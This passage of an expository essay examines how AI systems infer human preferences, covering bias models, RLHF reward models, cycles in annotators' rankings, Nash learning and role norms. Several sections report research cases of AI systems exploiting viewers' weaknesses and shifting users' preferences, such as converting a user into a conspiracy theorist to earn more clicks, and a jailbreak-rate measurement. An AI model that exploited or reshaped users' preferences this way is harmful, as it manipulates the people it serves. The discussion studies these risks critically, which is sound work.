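A bias model serves much the same purpose as an economist's judgement about which choices are mistakes. Both rely on information from outside the choices to interpret them. The doctor's method for inferring an unconscious patient's wishes is a bias model, so Infante and colleagues' objection to preference purification applies equally to a machine that uses the same method.

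But the two methods treat mistaken choices differently. When Norma picked the yellow box because she thought it contained bananas, Bernheim discarded her choice. A machine that models her false belief would keep the choice and infer that she prefers bananas to apples. Modeling her belief reveals more about her preferences but can go wrong in more ways, because it requires knowing what she believed, while Bernheim's method requires knowing only that she misunderstood.

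The economist can also give a partial answer, because P\* can leave options unranked. The sophisticated walker understands everything, including her own weakness for doughnuts, so none of her choices counts as a mistake by Bernheim's test. Evans and colleagues' program nevertheless assigns her one utility function and treats temptation as a departure from it. The program allows for uncertainty about which utility function she has, but not for the possibility that she has none. More data can't correct that assumption, because a program of this kind only compares the explanations its designers gave it.

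Bernheim and Rangel don't escape Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, even though P\* doesn't assign anybody a reward function or a decision procedure. P\* would rank everything backwards for a perfectly anti-rational person. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this problem by treating choice as the standard for welfare, which is itself a normative assumption. Anyone who instead treats choices as evidence of what people want has to assume that people are at least roughly rational. Economists have rarely needed to defend that assumption, because everyone they argue with shares it.

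A model of someone's biases can also be used against that person's interests. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that recommends one video a day, and gave each viewer five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. A system given both and optimized only to get viewers to finish the video succeeded about 77% of the time, but its viewers would have been better off doing something else. A system that picked whatever viewers would most enjoy got them to finish only 46% of the time but left them better off. Among the systems that started with partial information, the one given only viewers' weaknesses did the most harm at first, and the one given only their preferences did the least.

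Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn people's values directly, rather than learn their biases and use them to infer values from behaviour. Their simulation supports the warning about exploitation, although it assumes that viewers get nothing from a cliffhanger. The simulation doesn't show how a machine could learn values directly. If a machine asks people what they want, their answers are also behaviour, and can depend on the wording of the question.

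## Language models trained on people's comparisons

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, ask people what they want, usually by having them pick the better of two answers the model wrote to the same request. The developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. They then adjust the language model until it writes higher-scoring answers, while keeping it fairly close to its earlier behaviour. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

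In economic terms, the reward model is a utility function inferred from choices. The choices usually come from many people, but developers fit one function to all of them.

### One score for each answer

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) is the score of answer a, then

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

This is the earlier formula for random errors, applied to two options. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer one point ahead wins 73% of the time. The developers look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

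The formula assumes that all the choices reflect one consistent scale. Suppose a beats b in two thirds of comparisons, which is odds of 2 to 1, and b beats c at the same odds. On a single scale the odds multiply, so a must beat c at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time.

Now suppose that c beats a in two thirds of comparisons instead, and that people compare each pair equally often. Raising a's score makes its wins more probable and its losses less probable. The fit is best when these effects balance, so that each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Answer a wins two thirds of its comparisons with b and one third of those with c, so it wins half overall, and so do b and c. Only equal scores predict this. The reward model therefore gives all three answers the same score, as it would if people had chosen at random, and predicts even odds for every pair, although the real odds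 are 2 to 1.

The rankings of Ann, Ben and Carla produce exactly these proportions, but so could one person whose preferences run in a circle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) studies cycles that arise when different people's preferences are combined. It requires only that the answer a majority prefers get the higher score, whatever formula links scores to choices. If there are no ties, such scores exist if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle.

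With three answers, cycles occur for about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings. With many answers, cycles become almost certain if people's rankings are drawn independently from a distribution that doesn't favour any answer too heavily. A cycle among bad answers does no harm, so it matters more whether one answer beats all the others. With three annotators and n answers, the probability that one does falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The results for many answers describe what happens as the number of answers grows without limit, so they apply less well to a developer who compares a handful of answers, one of which is plainly right.

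Liu and colleagues assume that each person has a consistent ranking, because circular preferences would make it "impossible to align with a single individual, let alone a group". Their theorem therefore doesn't cover people with inconsistent preferences, which is the harder case.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgements but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the annotator's identity, their instructions or the day of the week. Ann's two frames are hidden context if nobody records which one she was in.

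They prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a reward model fitted by the usual method ranks answers by *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the others. Because of the balance described above, the fitted scores must reproduce each answer's total wins, so the answer with more wins gets the higher score.

The Borda count can differ from both majority preference and average utility. Suppose 60% of people prefer a to b and b to c, while the other 40% prefer b to c and c to a. Suppose also that we can compare utilities between people.

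| Answer | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

The reward model ranks b first, because everybody prefers it to c. Yet a has the highest average utility and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. If the developers had left c out of the comparisons, a would have come first. This dependence on a third option violates Arrow's independence condition.

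People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer c to b, answer b would win only 40% of its comparisons and c would win 50%, so their favourite would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic case, a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer American students pay for college. If 80% find the information slightly annoying and 20% badly need it, including it gives higher average utility, because the average counts how strongly the 20% need it, but the reward model learns to leave it out. However, using an average can be dangerous because it also gives a lot of weight to people with extreme preferences.

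The two methods agree if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are. The village had the same difficulty, because the residents' rankings didn't show how strongly they felt.

When the hidden context is a frame, each frame counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the data, so whoever designs the annotation page helps decide which answers score highest.

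Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness judgments, one on the harmlessness judgments and one on both. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one in response to a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness alone in 4%, and the one trained on both in 25%. But the model trained on harmlessness alone was no better than chance at predicting the helpfulness judgments.

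Their remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range is a sign of hidden context. If developers then judge each answer by the bottom of its range, an answer that is very helpful but harmful gets a low score. In one version, this cut the jailbreak rate from 32% to 13% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. Danan's cautious rule is similar, since it rates an option by the lowest utility each person might get from it.

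### How consistent are the annotators?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. The requests came from their own ChatGPT histories, so the topics were familiar. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They made the same choice again in 74% of cases where they had first called one answer "much better", but in only 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

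Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and some of them may have found the two answers nearly equal. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the strong preferences, and it predicted 73% of them correctly. If people contradict themselves on about a quarter of such judgements, a model is unlikely to do much better.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers express no preference. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. In two datasets of judgements about AI outputs, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and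 moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

These are large effects, but they don't show that the filtered verdicts are better. If inconsistent annotators lean in one direction, filtering them out may remove noise or a group whose views differ from everyone else's. Annotators can also be consistent without sharing a standard. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both would pass a consistency test.

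In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. For four of each person's choices, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and often praised the answer they had just rejected.

Nobody swaps answers in ordinary training, so this figure isn't an error rate for the data. Participants saw only one answer on the page, and they may have had good reasons for a choice and then forgotten which text they had chosen. The experiment does cast doubt on using annotators' explanations to check their choices. Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

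Wu then trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the model's ranking accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer would probably not notice. Reversing 30% did much more damage when the reversed pairs were the close ones. The repeated judgements suggest that people are least reliable on close pairs, so errors in real data may do more harm than the overall error rate implies.

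Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as judges, but models can be inconsistent too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that three models judging long answers violated transitivity at rates of 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes such cycles to a mixture of consistent rankings, which is how Regenwetter and colleagues explained the apparent cycles in the choices of Tversky's students. Researchers can rarely tell from ordinary training data whether a human annotator's choices form cycles, because the same person would have to compare all three pairs in a set of three answers.

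Some developers treat cycles as errors to remove. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that corrects labels, or gives them less weight, when they create a cycle that contradicts a trusted reward model. In its tests of agreement, this mixture of human and machine labelling scored 93% on objective items and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people alone. That is an improvement if the cycles come from carelessness. But Carol could repair her cycle in several ways, each of which led to a different group ranking, and in this process the trusted reward model determines which repair is made.

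### A method that tolerates cycles

*Nash learning from human feedback* directly estimates how often people prefer one answer to another, instead of giving each answer a score. It then sets up a game between two models, in which the winner is the model whose answer people would prefer. The solution is a way of answering that no rival can beat more than half the time.

In the cycle with odds of 2 to 1, a model that always gives answer a loses more often than it wins against one that always gives c. A model that gives each answer a third of the time doesn't lose more often than it wins against any other model. For example, against a model that always gives a, it wins half the time when it answers a, a third of the time when it answers b and two thirds of the time when it answers c, so it wins half the time overall. This is the rule that Brandl and Brandt derived for groups that may choose lotteries.

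Liu and colleagues recommend the method because it can preserve minority preferences. They also prove that it mixes answers only when no single answer beats all the others. In the table above, a beats both b and c, so the model would always answer a and the 40% would never get b. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes instead to represent groups in proportion to their size. Neither approach distinguishes a cycle in a group's combined preferences from a cycle in one person's preferences. Someone who can't decide between three answers gains little from getting one at random.

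Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility such methods can lose. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities multiplied by β. A larger β means fewer errors. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

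If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With β = 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. The bound is still about 2.5, which means no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average utility.

Suppose that in one population, 60% of people prefer answer a to answer b by 0.5 and 40% prefer b to a by 1. Answer a wins about 56% of comparisons, although b is better by 0.1 on average. In a second population, everybody prefers a by about 0.05. Answer a again wins about 56% of comparisons, but here a is better on average. Someone who sees only one choice per person can't tell the two populations apart. Many repeated choices from each person would show how strong their preferences are.

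As β grows, Nash learning comes as close to the bound as any method can. RLHF does at least about twice as badly, even when nothing limits how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. With that limit, its worst case can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues argue strongly that Nash learning protects against bad cases, but their bounds don't measure how often such cases arise. They also assume that every person has a fixed utility function, which may not be true of the annotators who changed their minds.

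### When the system changes what people want

A chatbot that someone uses every day may change the preferences its developers want it to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob currently never wants to see them, but if the system shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and always want to see them.

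Suppose the system scores each step by what Bob wants at the time. The first conspiracy theory counts as −100, because he still dislikes them, and each later one counts as 100. After three steps the total is 100, so the system does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to collect clicks over a long period have roughly this incentive, since a click reflects what a user likes at that moment.

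We could judge every step by Bob's initial preferences instead. That would protect Bob, but it would lock in the preferences of someone who starts out as a conspiracy theorist. It would also harm a user who comes to a therapy chatbot with unhealthy habits of thought, because the chatbot would encourage those habits.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. Each one either rewards influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the system can often do nothing. They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome. Ann's music lessons are an example, since she doesn't want to hear string quartets now but would after a year of lessons. The numbers don't distinguish the lessons from the conspiracy theories, so we need other grounds for judging which change is an improvement.

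### Acting only where rankings agree

One response is to act only on comparisons that enough people agree on. Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit suggested in 2022 that an AI system could follow a partial social ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked, as the Pareto criterion does in the village.

Much depends on what "sufficiently" means. Two thirds of the village agree on each step of its cycle, so a simple majority isn't enough. With more options, even larger majorities can form cycles. Suppose ten people rank ten options in the same order, except that each starts at a different point and wraps around from the end to the beginning. Then 90% of them prefer each option to the next, and 90% also prefer the last to the first. To exclude every such cycle, the system would have to require near-unanimity, and then it would rank very little.

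One of Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives for changing preferences allows influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. A way of acting qualifies if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails this test because it is worse than doing nothing according to his present preferences.

The rule is similar to P\*, which ranks one option above another only if no frame contradicts the ranking. It also has a similar drawback, because it rejects Ann's music lessons along with the conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction passes the test by construction, so a system that follows the rule may often do nothing.

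When a person's preferences conflict over time, doing nothing also favors one of them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then one day asks it to order fast food. If the assistant won't act because the two requests conflict, it is in effect following the earlier one.

Unlike P\*, the rule has the further problem that the preferences a person might come to have depend partly on what the system can do. A more persuasive system could lead Bob to more sets of preferences, each with a veto, so the rule would permit less as systems became better at influencing people. That may be safer, but it would make the most capable assistants the least useful. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective will work in every case, but they take some comfort in how people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory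 of whose preferences count.

### Role norms and values in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences should not be the target of alignment. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, some values can't be measured on a common scale, and preferences differ between contexts. They conclude that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these norms.

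This is practical because an assistant wouldn't have to work out which of Alice's preferences was the true one. A good human assistant who received Alice's order might remind her of her earlier request and then carry out the order. People who disagree about what is good for Alice may still agree that an assistant should behave this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect many systems with different norms, so nobody would need to find one ranking for all of humanity.

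But somebody has to decide who has a stake, and what to do when these people disagree. If the norms need everyone's consent, one person can block them. If a majority is enough, its preferences between norms can form a cycle, as they can between parks and pools. And if people's answers depend on the proposal's wording, so does their agreement on norms. Buchanan faced the same problem when he moved from judging outcomes to judging rules. Role norms probably narrow the disagreement, since people often know what to expect of a doctor or a secretary, but general-purpose AI assistants have no such tradition.

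Written norms still have to be interpreted. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to be helpful doesn't specify whether the system should supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

Edelman and colleagues raise a related objection to preferences, that a ranking doesn't record why a person holds it. A record of somebody scrolling for hours looks the same whether they are enjoying the company of friends or can't stop. Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which restrict what can count as a value and record how values support one another. They want companies and public institutions to use them too, because an AI system that serves its owner perfectly may still harm everyone else.

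One method uses a language model to interview people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, instead of which reply they prefer. People who would support opposite slogans may name similar considerations, such as kindness or support. The method counts these as values, but excludes aims that are only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth.

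Whoever defines what counts as a value gains a lot of power. Edelman and colleagues want to separate lasting values from passing tastes, but Sugden's desire for a cold drink was a passing taste, and he still valued the opportunity to buy one. The interview is also another frame, because the language model conducting it could influence what people say they value. Edelman and colleagues warn that people in long conversations with an AI system may simply accept what it suggests.

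Some economists try to correct people's preferences. Edelman and colleagues reply that such corrections already rely on outside judgements, for example about what counts as full information. That is true, and Bernheim and Rangel accept it when they ask analysts to justify excluding any choice. Stating the judgements openly is an improvement, but it doesn't show that they are right. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical, and Kanwal and Tran complain that it lacks a mechanism for training or controlling a system.

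Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and try to set limits on how. A system should promote a person's well-being, but only in ways that meet these constraints:

- the person's wants, goals and values don't come into too much conflict with one another;
- at the end, the person doesn't regret how things went;
- the system changes the person's preferences only by a limited amount, and not too fast;
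- the system doesn't make the person's factual beliefs less accurate;
- when the system is unsure what the person wants, it keeps the person's options open.

The constraint on regret doesn't protect Bob, because he will have no regrets once he is a conspiracy theorist. The constraint on inner conflict doesn't protect him either if he now believes and wants the same things wholeheartedly. The constraint on factual beliefs does protect him, provided that somebody can establish that the theories are false. No facts are in dispute in the case of Ann's music lessons, so the answer there depends entirely on how much change the system may cause.

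To measure that change, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences at each step with what they would have been under some baseline. A year of lessons may count as a large and suspect influence if the baseline is no intervention, but as no influence if it is an ordinary human teacher. Kanwal and Tran suggest that education may call for the teacher baseline, and concede that the no-intervention baseline works badly for people whose present preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They leave open the baseline, the limits and how to measure preferences, and say that these are partly ethical choices.

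Even with their constraints, the system also needs to know what is good for a person, because it has to promote that person's well-being. Kanwal and Tran say nobody can observe well-being directly, so the system must estimate it from behaviour, feedback and language. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, it can't make that estimate from behaviour without assumptions about how people's choices relate to what they want. Requiring inner harmony adds another such assumption, and a system could meet that requirement in Alice's case by persuading her to stop worrying about her health.
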